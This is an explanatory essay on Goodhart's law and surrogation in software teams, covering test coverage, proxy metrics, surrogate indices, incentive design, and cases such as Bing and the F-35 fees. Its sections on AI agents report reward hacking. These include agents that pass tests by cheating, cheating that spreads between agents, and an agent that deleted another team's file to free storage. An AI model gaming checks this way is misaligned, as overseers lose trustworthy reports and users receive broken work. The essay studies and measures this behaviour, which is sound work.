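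In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write more than 100,000 tests for Java code with known faults. When the models worked from the corrected code, coverage helped to show which models' tests would catch faults introduced later. When they worked from the faulty code, coverage was an unreliable guide to whether the tests would expose the fault. This is probably because a model may assume that the code it reads is correct. If invoicing software charges tax twice, for example, the model may write a test that expects double tax. That test would raise coverage, but it would fail if someone fixed the fault.

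All these studies compare existing test suites, and none measures what happens when a company orders its developers to reach 90% coverage. The easiest way to meet that target is to write tests that run a lot of code but check very little, so coverage is probably more weakly linked to fault detection under such an order than in the published data.

### The curve that rises and then falls

As people optimise a proxy harder, the goal may improve at first and then get worse, while the proxy keeps improving. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens in reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI. The system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more.

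The researchers created thousands of small artificial worlds, such as grids of squares for an agent to cross. They gave each world a true reward and several proxies that differed from it by varying amounts, then optimised each proxy increasingly hard. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward was lower when the proxy was fully optimised than at some earlier point. That figure depends on the worlds and rewards the researchers chose, so it isn't an estimate for software projects.

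Their geometric explanation is that a proxy and a goal can point in somewhat different directions and still rise together while there is room to improve both. Once the agent reaches a limit, it can raise the proxy further only by moving along that limit, which may take it away from the goal.

Suppose an AI agent can put up to nine units of effort into a programming task. Each unit on cases the tests check adds 2 to the test score and 1 to the software's value. Each unit on other cases adds 1 to the score and 2 to the value. Training increases each kind of effort in proportion to its effect on the score, so the agent puts two units into tested cases for every unit it puts into the others, until it reaches the nine-unit limit.

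| Effort on tested cases | Effort on other cases | Test score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| 8 | 1 | 17 | 10 |
| 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |

Value rises with the score until the score reaches 15. After that, the agent can score higher only by taking effort away from the untested cases, so value falls from 12 to 9. Someone who sees only the score won't notice that value has peaked. But the fully trained agent is still more useful than it was at a score of 10, so the later drop doesn't mean the training as a whole was a mistake.

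Karwowski and colleagues used the geometry to devise a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the fall. They also describe an experiment by Gao and colleagues, published the same year, in which language models were trained to score well with an automatic judge. The models' quality, measured by a more trusted standard, rose and then fell. The fall was less steep when the judge was a larger model or was trained on more data, so a better proxy can withstand more optimization pressure.

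Since then, much of the evidence has come from commercial AI agents instead of artificial worlds. It mostly concerns how often agents take shortcuts or how good their finished work is. Tracing the curve itself would require measuring the value of an agent's work at several stages of its training.

### Patches that pass and patches that maintainers accept

Developers of AI coding agents train and judge them largely with tests, because a computer can run a test thousands of times without human help. One well-known benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problems from open-source projects. For each problem, the agent writes a patch (a proposed code change) and succeeds if the patched program passes the project's tests.

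Projects have a stricter standard than passing tests, because a maintainer reads each patch and decides whether to accept it. In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. Nobody told them which patches came from AI.

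The maintainers accepted 68% of the human patches, even though their own projects had accepted all of them. They accepted only about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed the tests. After an adjustment for the maintainers' strictness with the human patches, roughly half of the passing AI patches were still not acceptable. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the program or did not fix the problem.

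Passing the same tests was therefore weaker evidence of good work when an agent had written the patch. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the human patches had already been reviewed and the tests had come with them. The agents had one attempt each and no chance to respond to criticism, which a human contributor normally has. They were also models from 2024 and 2025, and today's agents are much better. The result is a reason not to read a 60% score as 60% of problems solved to a maintainer's satisfaction, but it doesn't show that agents can't meet that standard.

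Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI warns that tests taken from open-source patches may reject valid solutions, because developers wrote those tests to check one specific change. This seems to have been rare in the maintainers' sample. They looked at failed patches for 27 problems and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem.

### How often agents cheat

Agents sometimes pass a check in a way that defeats its purpose, which AI researchers call reward hacking. This differs from writing clumsy code, where the agent has usually still tried to solve the problem. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes reward hacking in all of the institute's capability evaluations. NIST, the American standards agency, has documented agents that solved a test task using information they would not have had in the real situation.

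In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* defines the rate as the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

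| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Four models with downloadable weights | Several | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
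| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance, but small differences could be. The margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon. The lowest of 20 scores probably also owes a little to luck. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

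The rates also depend on the scenarios Gray Swan wrote, so they do not predict how often an agent will cheat at a particular company. Gray Swan's definition of cheating is broader than fooling a test and includes, for example, an agent that was supposed to free storage space and did so by deleting a file another team was using.

A difference in cheating rates matters to anyone who compares agents by their test results. Suppose two agents each pass 90 out of 100 tasks, but one cheated on 1 of the tasks it passed and the other on 50. The first agent solved 89 tasks and the second solved 40.

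Whether agents cheat also seems to depend on what they know about the check and about each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see any work by teammates. Of those that then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. On a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of agents that had seen none. One bad shortcut could therefore spread quickly at a company that runs hundreds of agents on shared code.

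Cheating is hard to count because people and AI judges both overlook some of it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids this problem by planting shortcuts in coding tasks, so that a computer can detect when an agent uses one. This works only for the planted shortcuts, so an agent that cheats in another way may still escape notice.

### Making a pass informative again

A company can learn more from tests that the code's author has not seen. The invoicing software with five special rules passes all 50 visible tests, but it would pass only about 45 of 50 new ones drawn at random. A large gap between the two results is a sign that someone wrote the code to fit the visible tests.

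Hidden tests become less reliable with use. If the company tells its developers which hidden tests failed, the developers can write special rules for those tests as well. An agent with wide access to the company's files may also find the tests or their answers. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that they don't end up in the data companies use to train new models.

Human reviewers can notice special rules immediately and judge whether other people will be able to maintain the code. But their time is scarce, and their opinions vary enough that maintainers rejected about a third of their projects' own past patches. AI reviewers are faster, but rejecting a cheat may not stop it from spreading. In one of Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. Removing rejected work from the files that other agents can read would probably help.

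Real use exposes software to cases that nobody thought to test. The invoicing company could run both the old and new versions on last month's invoices and investigate every difference before letting a few customers use the new one. A fault that affects one invoice in 10,000 may still take months to appear, and by then a customer will have sent a wrong bill.

In machine-checked proof, developers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and a proof checker confirms that the code meets it for every possible input rather than a sample. If the specification defines the correct total for any invoice, a program with special rules for 50 invoices passes only if it also gets all the others right.

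The proof shows only that the code meets its specification. If the specification contains last year's tax rate, the company can have a valid proof and still send 10,000 wrong invoices. An agent that writes both the specification and the code may also choose requirements that are easy to meet. For example, it could require only that the program never send a reminder to a customer who has already paid, and a program that sends no reminders at all would meet that requirement. Someone who knows what small firms need therefore has to read the specification, though it is often much shorter than the code.

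## When people come to treat the measure as the goal

A team that knows what small firms need may still lose sight of it after months of working towards a feature count. A developer who splits one reminder feature into three is gaming the count, because she knows that customers gain nothing from the split. Her colleague may believe that the release went well because it contained ten features, and never wonder whether the firms get paid sooner. He has come to treat the measure as the goal, which is called surrogation.

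Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) coined the term "surrogation" in *Lost in Translation*. They explain surrogation by attribute substitution, in which people answer an easy question in place of a hard one without noticing. In July, for example, people may answer the quick question "Did we release ten features?" instead of the harder one, "Are the small firms better off?"

Gaming and surrogation can look the same from outside, but removing the reward should distinguish them. Suppose the employer announces in May that the budget no longer depends on the count, and asks the team to do whatever gets the firms their money soonest. A team that was gaming the count would stop splitting features and test the reminders, while one that had surrogated would carry on with the tenth feature because it believes the firms need more features. By this standard, Michael Lynch was not surrogating when he neglected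 maintenance at Google to win promotion, since he knew what the maintenance was worth.

Gaming a measure can lead people to treat it as the goal. SF Magazine's *Let Me Explain!* describes support technicians who try to close as many tickets per shift as possible instead of solving problems quickly and reliably. It cites a 2019 study by Jeremiah Bentley, who found that people distorted their work less, and surrogated less (treated the measure as the goal), when they could explain their decisions in writing. Bentley's results also suggest that people first change their decisions to suit a rewarded measure and then come to believe in it, perhaps because acting against one's beliefs is uncomfortable. For example, a developer who splits one feature into three to raise the count may come to believe that they really are three features.

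### What the experiments found

In two experiments on managers' decisions, Choi and his colleagues compared people whose pay depended on one measure of a company's strategy with people whose pay depended on several. A company that wants satisfied customers, for example, could pay a bonus on a survey score alone, or on the score together with repeat orders and complaints. People were more inclined to treat the measure as the goal when it alone determined their pay. They also kept favouring it after the bonus had ended, and when doing so cost them money, so self-interest cannot fully explain their choices.

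The same researchers then tested whether involving managers in the strategy reduces surrogation. *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013) reports that people who chose the strategy surrogated less, but that deliberating about it without making the choice had no such effect. If the invoicing company holds a workshop on whether to aim for earlier payment or fewer billing errors, and the director then decides alone, the workshop may do little to keep the developers focused on the goal.

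The researchers call taking part in the choice both necessary and sufficient to reduce surrogation. This can be true only of the kinds of involvement they compared, because other researchers have reduced surrogation in different ways. Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang ran an experiment, reported in *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), that let some managers adapt their own performance measures. This significantly reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and choosing one investment option meant giving up another.

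UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* describes researchers' example of a carmaker that wants to be innovative and counts the new features in each model. If customers begin to care more about after-sales service, a manager who can change the measures may add one for service. The researchers think that being asked whether a measure still fits reminds managers that the measure is separate from the strategy.

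Surrogation may not require a reward. According to *Making your numbers*, an article from the consulting firm Roland Berger, Tayler's later research found that people focus on a number once they know someone is collecting it, even if nothing depends on it. Robert Austin's advice to use measures for information instead of rewards may therefore do more to prevent gaming than to prevent surrogation.

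Tayler's explanation in *Making your numbers* is that watching a number move takes less energy than thinking about why it should. The brain-imaging experiment in *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* gives this some support. Longer response times and more brain activity went with less surrogation. This is a correlation, so it does not prove that telling people to take their time would help.

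People also give more weight to numbers than to words or pictures. *Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 people. In one, participants chose between a cheaper hotel and a better-rated one. 51.6% chose the better-rated hotel when the rating was a number and the price a row of symbols, compared with 33.0% when the price was the number.

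The result suggests why "ten features" may be more persuasive in a meeting than "customers seem happier". The effect was stronger among people who felt comfortable with numbers, as many engineers presumably do. The participants were not surrogating, though, since none of them confused the rating with the quality of the stay.

### How far this applies to engineering teams

*The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) describes a similar experiment. Eighty online workers each played the general manager of a city's water treatment plant. They chose among nine ways of treating the water, all within the acceptable range, that saved money but reduced its quality. Half received a fixed sum and half received 20% of the savings. On the nine-step scale, the average choice was 4.6 with fixed pay and 7.0 with the bonus.

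Akinyele interprets the difference as surrogation, but it could equally be self-interest. A participant who understood that savings were not the plant's only purpose would still have earned more by choosing a cheaper treatment. The experiments that removed the bonus are better evidence of surrogation. Akinyele also told some participants that the city council was rigid about savings and others that it was flexible. This made no significant difference, but with only 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

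Surrogation could be weaker or stronger in an engineering project than in these tasks. The invoicing developers talk to colleagues and sometimes to customers, who may remind them what the software is for. But they also hear the feature count every week for months, whereas a participant playing a manager sees a measure for a single session. The experiments show that surrogation happens under controlled conditions, but they are weak evidence of how common it is in software teams.

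The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a closely related pattern, which he calls value capture, in which a simplified version of a value comes to dominate someone's reasoning. The main case in *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) is a magazine's ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Schools had to pursue a higher rank or lose applicants and donations, so they may have been responding to incentives. But many students seemed to want the highest-ranked school for its own sake, and stopped asking what they wanted from a legal education.

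Nguyen adds that people may keep describing their values as before while using the measure to make everyday decisions. The invoicing team could tell visitors that it exists to get small firms paid sooner, and still settle arguments by asking which option finishes more features. Surveying the team about its beliefs would then not reveal the problem.

### Wayne's weak and strong versions

Hillel Wayne, a writer on software, distinguishes two versions of Goodhart's law in *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*. In the weak version, people have a reason to game a measure, for example by closing bug reports without fixing the bugs. In the strong version, even people who pursue a measure honestly harm the goal if they pursue it far enough. Wayne firmly believes the strong version and thinks the harm is unavoidable, because a measure never exactly matches what people want.

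He is most interested in measures that engineers choose for themselves, which their managers may never hear about. Some programmers try to keep every function, a named block of code, as short as possible so that others can read it easily. Suppose a developer splits a 60-line function that calculates an invoice into twelve five-line functions. Each is easier to read alone, but a colleague trying to find out why the tax is wrong may have to follow the calculation through all twelve.

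Wayne's other examples include test coverage, time spent on activities such as code review, and benchmarks, which are standard speed tests. An engineer can raise a benchmark score by slowing down operations it doesn't test. He also mentions programmers who make their changes smaller to improve DORA's delivery measures. He calls the size of a change a proxy of a proxy because those measures already stand in for good performance.

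### Does honest pursuit always do harm?

Suppose the invoicing software has 100 known bugs, and the developers honestly fix the most serious ones first. The first fix is worth 1,980 dollars to the company and its customers, and each later fix is worth 20 dollars less than the one before, so the hundredth is worth nothing. Each fix costs 800 dollars.

| Bugs fixed | Bugs left | Total benefit, in dollars | Total cost, in dollars | Net value, in dollars |
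|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | 50,700 | 24,000 | 26,700 |
| 60 | 40 | 83,400 | 48,000 | 35,400 |
| 100 | 0 | 99,000 | 80,000 | 19,000 |

After 60 fixes, the count keeps improving while the net value falls. In that sense Wayne is right that honest pursuit eventually does harm. But fixing every bug still leaves the company 19,000 dollars better off than fixing none. If each fix cost 1,000 dollars, fixing them all would lose the company 1,000 dollars, so whether the total effect is harmful depends on the costs and gains.

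Much of this loss would occur even if the company could measure reliability perfectly, because it would still lose money by improving reliability past the point where the next improvement costs more than it is worth. Wayne's argument depends on losses caused by a faulty measure. He has seen engineers fix bugs in ways that made a system less reliable but added nothing to the bug tracker, so the bug count improved while reliability fell.

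The strong version does not always hold. Optimising the proxy fully did no such harm in about four-fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, and the goal reaches its maximum in two of Majka and El-Mhamdi's four forms. Real software has more unmeasured qualities than these models, which makes harm more likely, but not certain. Some measures also reach a limit before optimising them does any damage, such as the number of open bugs, which cannot fall below zero.

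Wayne bases his main argument for the strong version on the peacock's tail. Peahens choose mates with splendid plumage, a sign of fitness because only a healthy bird has energy to spare for it. Over generations, the plumage itself becomes the goal, at the expense of the birds' fitness. Wayne notes that biologists still dispute what the tail is for. Even if his account is correct, one case cannot establish a law about every measure, and Wayne himself points out that evolution, unlike people, is mindless.

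A developer who remembers why she is counting bugs can stop fixing them after about 60, while one who has come to treat the count as the goal will probably continue until none are left. In Nguyen's example of using a measure without losing control of it, someone who wants to be healthier counts his steps for a few months, then asks whether his body feels better, and keeps, changes or drops the step count accordingly. Wayne likewise ends by recommending engineering judgement, and admits that this is hard to turn into a procedure.

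### Feature factories and the build trap

John Cutler, who coaches product teams, popularised the term "feature factory" in 2016 for companies where shipping seems to have become the purpose. A developer friend had complained of sitting in a factory and sending features down the line. In such a company, teams celebrate releases but rarely discuss what the releases achieved. They move straight to the next project and almost never remove a feature. Cutler also noticed that a company may choose its features very carefully but hardly check whether it chose well.

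The consultant Melissa Perri calls a similar condition the build trap. In O'Reilly's *Part I. The Build Trap*, an extract from her 2018 book, she defines it as being stuck measuring success by outputs rather than outcomes. She thinks companies fall into it when they don't understand their customers' problems well enough to say what would be valuable, so they count features instead.

Her example there is a company she calls Marquetly, which sells online courses for marketers. Its revenue was growing by about 30% a year, but she told its chief executive that problems with process, strategy and organisation were keeping it from its goals. Its managers would have seen little sign of these problems from sales alone.

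These accounts describe the problem usefully, but they don't show how common it is. Consultants mostly see companies that have asked for help. Cutler was working for Amplitude, which sells software for measuring how people use products, when he returned to the subject in *12 signs you're working in a feature factory* (2019).

A company can also become a feature factory without anyone there treating the feature count as the goal. Cutler's friend clearly knew that features were not the same as value, or he would not have complained. Developers may go along with a feature count because their managers believe in it, and the managers may go along because the board asks for it. Explaining the goal again would help people who had forgotten it, but this developer needed permission to act on what he already knew.

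### What the invoicing team stops asking

On 1 July, the invoicing team holds a small party to celebrate releasing its ten features. The next morning, the team discusses what to build for December. Nobody has lied or cut corners, but nobody asks how many firms have switched on the payment reminders, whether those firms are paid sooner, or whether any of the new features made their work harder.

Suppose 60 of the company's 300 customers have switched on the reminders, and their average wait for payment has fallen from 40 days to 34. For the other 240, it has fallen from 40 days to 39. The reminders may shorten the wait by about five days, though the firms that switched them on may also be better organised. Most firms have not found the setting, which is three menus deep.

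Moving the setting to the front page would take a day and might do more for the firms than all the features planned for December. A team that treats shipping dates and feature counts as the goal will probably never discover this, because it has considered the reminders finished since June. It may also forecast the value of the December features just as badly, since it never compared its last forecasts with the results.

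### Signs that a team has lost sight of the goal

| Sign | What supports it |
|---|---|
| One number decides how the team and its managers judge success. | Experiments in which pay on a single measure led to more surrogation than pay on several |
| Nobody has reconsidered the measure, although customers or competitors have changed. | An experiment in which freedom to adapt measures reduced surrogation |
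| People can justify a decision by the number alone. | Bentley's finding that explaining decisions reduced surrogation |
| The team keeps raising the number after the reward for it has ended. | Experiments in which people kept favouring a measure without a bonus |
| People settle difficult choices quickly by looking at the number. | A correlation in the brain-imaging experiment |
| The team celebrates releases and does not return to see what they achieved. | Practitioners' experience |
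| The team never removes a feature. | Practitioners' experience, with indirect support from feature tests |

The experiments tested what causes or reduces surrogation, so they are only indirect evidence for these signs. A team with a single measure may still think carefully about its customers.

A team that has released ten features and found nothing to remove or repair has probably not looked for problems. If a third of the invoicing team's ideas do harm, as at Microsoft, the chance that none of its ten features does is about 2%.

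Before the release, a manager could also ask each developer separately what would make it a failure even if all ten features came out on time. A developer who answers that the firms might still wait 40 days for their money has kept the goal in mind, but one who can't think of anything may have begun to mistake the feature count for the goal.

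## Measures and incentives that stay closer to value

Product value takes too long to appear, so even a team that keeps its goal in mind needs something else to measure. The team can look for a proxy that is hard to raise without helping users, and its employer can be more careful about what to reward.

### A bug that made Bing look better

During a test on Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor search results. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing's executives had its share of all searches and its revenue per search among their top goals, so the bug looked like a success by both measures.

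Users who couldn't find an answer searched again and clicked on more ads, which looked more relevant beside the poor results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers to competitors.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries in a month into three factors:

queries = users × (sessions / user) × (queries / session)

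A session is a period of searching that ends after 30 minutes without activity. In a test, the number of users doesn't show which version is better, because the experimenters decide how many people see each one. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall may mean that people find answers faster or that they give up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key part of its measure of success, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often.

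Suppose 1,000 users each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries a month. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 lifts the total to 22,000. If disappointed users later cut back to 8 sessions, the total falls to 17,600. A company that watched only total queries would at first have mistaken the bug for an improvement.

Bing later worsened some users' results on purpose. Those users at first worked harder to refine their queries, then gradually came back less often. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment in a summary of what specialists from 15 online platforms know about long-term effects.

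The drawback of sessions per user is that it hardly changes. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi reports that the typical change across thousands of Bing experiments was only about 0.25%, and that he would suspect an error if a test showed a gain of 2%. The measure can be hard to raise even with good work, so many teams would learn little from it about whether they had helped.

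### Predicting long-term effects

A company with enough records can check which short-term measures have predicted long-term results. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several such measures into one prediction. In the simplest version, the company uses old records to give each measure a weight, then multiplies the weights by the effects it sees in a new test:

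predicted long-term effect = w₁ × (effect on measure 1) + w₂ × (effect on measure 2)

Suppose the invoicing company wants to predict how much sooner small firms will be paid over the next year. In its old records, payment came 0.2 days sooner for each extra percentage point of invoices with a reminder, and 0.1 days sooner for each extra point of invoices that customers opened within a week. In a one-month test, a new version raises the share of invoices with a reminder by 10 points and the share opened within a week by 5. The company therefore predicts that firms will be paid 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 days sooner.

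Athey and colleagues tried the method on a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results. They took the weights from three locations and the short-term effects from a randomised experiment in a fourth. Six quarters of data were enough to produce an estimate close to the programme's actual long-term effect. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020), a business study, found that after the first month, predictions of this kind were indistinguishable from the measured effect on 18 months of revenue. Choosing whom to target by short-term revenue alone did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

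A measure that predicts well may still be useless in a small test if it is too noisy. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two considerations in one formula:

proxy quality = r / √(1 + noise / signal)

Here r is the correlation between a change's true effect on the short-term measure and its true effect on the long-term outcome. Noise is the variance of the chance error in the new test, and signal is the variance of the measure's true effects across past tests. A larger test has less noise. The invoicing company might have these two candidates:

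| Measure | r | Noise / signal in a small test | Quality in a small test | Quality in a test 100 times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices with a reminder | 0.6 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Invoices paid within 14 days | 0.9 | 8 | 0.30 | 0.87 |

Payment within 14 days is much closer to the goal, but a company with few customers would make better decisions by watching reminders.

The true effects are unknown, so Tripuraneni and colleagues estimate r with a statistical model. Correlating the measured effects directly can make a proxy look too good, because chance differences between groups of users may raise both numbers. In 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system, their best mixture of three measures had a quality of 0.30, where 1 is perfect. This was a modest improvement over the best single measure, which had a quality of 0.26.

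Teams may not need elaborate predictions of long-term outcomes. Specialists told Sigerson and colleagues that the short-term version of an outcome is often hard to beat as a predictor, such as using this week's visits to predict visits in six months. At Netflix, decisions made after two weeks would have matched those made after two months in 95% of 200 tests.

### When the prediction fails

All these methods depend on the next change resembling earlier ones. According to Athey and colleagues, the change must affect the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and those measures must relate to the outcome in the same way in the new test as in the old records.

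The invoicing team could easily break the link between reminders and earlier payment. In the old records, firms had to switch on reminders themselves, and the ones that did were probably better organised. If the team now switches reminders on for everyone, the share of invoices with a reminder might rise by 60 points. The old weight of 0.2 would then predict payment 12 days sooner, but part of that weight came from good organisation, and the new setting does not make firms better organised.

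Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. Clicks on informative ads may predict purchases, but a company that switches to clickbait will get more clicks without selling more. Adding a second measure, such as time spent on the seller's website, reduces the error but may not eliminate it.

A measure that has predicted well can stop doing so when a team aims at it. A participant in the workshop behind *Evaluating for the Long Term* imagined a company where people active after 7 days tend to be active after 60. Sending everyone a notification every seven days would raise the early number without giving people a reason to stay. Workshop participants also warned that simple short-term measures can perform poorly for new products and radical changes, which is often when a company most wants a prediction.

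Facebook has seen the effects of product changes reverse over time, in both directions. When it removed some quality checks from the ranking of posts for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only the most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the site at first and more after a year. Such reversals seem to be rare, but a company has to run at least a few long tests to find them.

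### Measuring to inform and measuring to motivate

Even a good proxy can deteriorate once rewards depend on it. In *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*, Austin (1996) used an economic model and interviews with eight experts on software measurement to study why. In InformIT's extract from the book, *The Intended Uses of Performance Measurement in Organizations*, he explains that managers may use a measure to make people work harder or differently, or to learn how the work is going. A measure used for learning should not change behaviour, because it describes normal work best when people act as if nobody were measuring them.

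For example, the invoicing company could count wrong reminders to find out what causes them, or it could cut the team's bonus for each one. Cutting the bonus gives developers a reason to leave wrong reminders out of the log, and the company may then lose the information it needs to fix the fault. Using measures only for information is therefore a remedy for gaming and for warnings that never reach senior managers.

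Separating measurement from motivation is hard. E.G. Tilford, one of Austin's experts, admitted that he did not know how to do it (O'Reilly's *Chapter Thirteen. Purely Informational Measurement*). Code Arcana's *A review of Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations* (2018) reads Austin as showing that people always react to a measure they know about. Amazon mixed the two uses in its October memo when it invited engineers to consider their AI use when thinking about their careers.

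A company can partly protect its measures from distortion by not applying them to individuals. *EngThrive* (Houck, Bozarth and colleagues, 2026) describes Microsoft's system of the same name, which measures how well its engineering organisation works. The dashboards cover teams of at least five people, and Microsoft does not use the figures to rank or evaluate engineers. The drawback is that managers have to find out in some other way who is struggling. The evidence that this approach protects the figures is mostly theory and experience, and it may not prevent surrogation, in which people come to treat the measure as the goal itself.

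In Austin's model, workers who want to please the customer and know what the customer wants divide their time well without a bonus. The Code Arcana review calls this knowledge of customers critical and notes that many companies keep it in a separate product department. It presents Austin's advice on how to get people to do more work as less convincing. For the invoicing company, an inexpensive first step would be to have each developer spend a day every few months watching a small firm send its invoices.

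### Smaller rewards without a cliff

If the company wants to reward the team, the multitask formula implies that a weak bonus is better because it draws less effort away from unmeasured work. How the bonus is structured also matters.

Suppose the company replaces the 100,000-dollar reward for meeting the date with a budget cut of 3,000 dollars for each week of delay, which is what a week of delay costs the company. Skipping two weeks of testing and tidying would then save the team 6,000 dollars, rather than earn it 100,000. The team still has some reason to skip this work, because it loses no money if wrong reminders follow, but pride in its work could plausibly outweigh 6,000 dollars.

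A weak reward motivates people less, and some will put work off. In the experiment in Chinese factories, bonuses raised output and lowered quality among workers used to flat wages. This suggests that a smaller bonus would affect both less, but the experiment doesn't show how small a bonus at a software company should be.

### The F-35's on-time fees

The F-35 fighter programme shows how a gradual reward can go wrong. The US government pays Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, extra fees for meeting goals such as on-time delivery. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, examined these fees in *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025).

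The contract for production lots 12 to 14 let Lockheed earn part of the on-time fee for an aircraft up to 60 days late, though the amount shrank each day. Between 2021 and 2024, Lockheed delivered lots 13 and 14 with some aircraft late, but still earned a large percentage of the available fee for those lots.

Lockheed's average delivery delay then grew from 61 days in 2023 to 238 days in 2024, when all 110 aircraft it delivered were late. These averages cover calendar years, not particular lots. The 60-day limit would have prevented the government from paying on-time fees for aircraft 238 days late.

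A sliding fee sensibly avoids a sudden loss on the due date. But this one paid Lockheed for some lateness and gave it no reason to hurry once an aircraft was more than 60 days late. An aircraft 61 days late earned no on-time fee, the same as one 238 days late.

In lots 15 to 17, Lockheed was going to miss most of the on-time fee because of delays to a hardware and software upgrade called TR-3. The programme office changed the contract so that Lockheed could earn some of the money in other ways, redirecting more than 100 million dollars to software laboratories and more than 100 million to repairs, upgraded hardware and test equipment. Those payments may have dealt with real causes of delay, but a contractor that can earn a missed fee in another way has less reason to worry about missing the next one.

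GAO concluded that the fees had largely failed to hold the contractors to their delivery dates, though we can't tell from the figures how late the aircraft would have been without them. Lockheed was waiting for unfinished software and missing parts, with more than 4,000 parts shortages in the final stage of production in February 2025. A larger fee could not have produced those parts quickly. GAO therefore also recommended that the Department of Defense evaluate how many aircraft Lockheed can deliver on time. The programme had not reduced its orders to that number, so some of the due dates were probably unrealistic whatever the fee.

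### Guardrails and weighted mixes

Pratt & Whitney, which makes the F-35's engines, earned fees for passing quality tests and keeping assembly time down, and paid penalties for late delivery. In 2024 it delivered all 123 engines late, by an average of 155 days. For lots 14 to 16, the penalties came to more than $10 million, but the company's fees for quick assembly more than made up for them. It received between 37% and 78% of the fees available for those lots, worth tens of millions of dollars.

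Hillel Wayne objects in *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering* that a weighted mix of measures, such as 0.7X + 0.3Y, is also subject to Goodhart's law. Suppose X scores the invoicing team's features and Y scores reliability. If the team raises X by 10 points and lets Y fall by 20, the mix rises by 7 − 6 = 1 point even though the software has become less reliable.

A guardrail measure prevents this trade by giving the team credit for X only if Y does not get worse. This protects work that people would otherwise neglect, provided someone can measure that work.

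Bing used guardrails when it tested extra links inside its ads. The links raised revenue but worsened measures of user experience, probably because the ads took up more of the page. Bing then reduced the average number of ads per query, and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars more a year with no overall effect on users. The company is reporting its own success, but the example shows that a guardrail can lead people to fix an idea they would otherwise have launched in a harmful form.

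Guardrails can also stop useful work. Wayne has seen teams conclude that they can't improve X because it would hurt Y, and can't improve Y because it would hurt X. Such teams have occasionally found the best balance, but he thinks they are more often stuck far from their goal. False alarms make this worse. If a company has ten independent guardrails and each gives a false alarm 5% of the time, about 40% of harmless changes will set off at least one.

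The opposite risk is missing harm, because a measure that barely moves, such as sessions per user, may not reveal a small loss in any single test. A company therefore does better to use a few guardrails and decide in advance how large a decline it will accept.

### Independent acceptance checks

Separate acceptance checks are a remedy for declaring milestones met too early. Someone who gains nothing from meeting the date decides whether the work is finished. The checks take time, and the checkers need enough authority to reject unfinished work.

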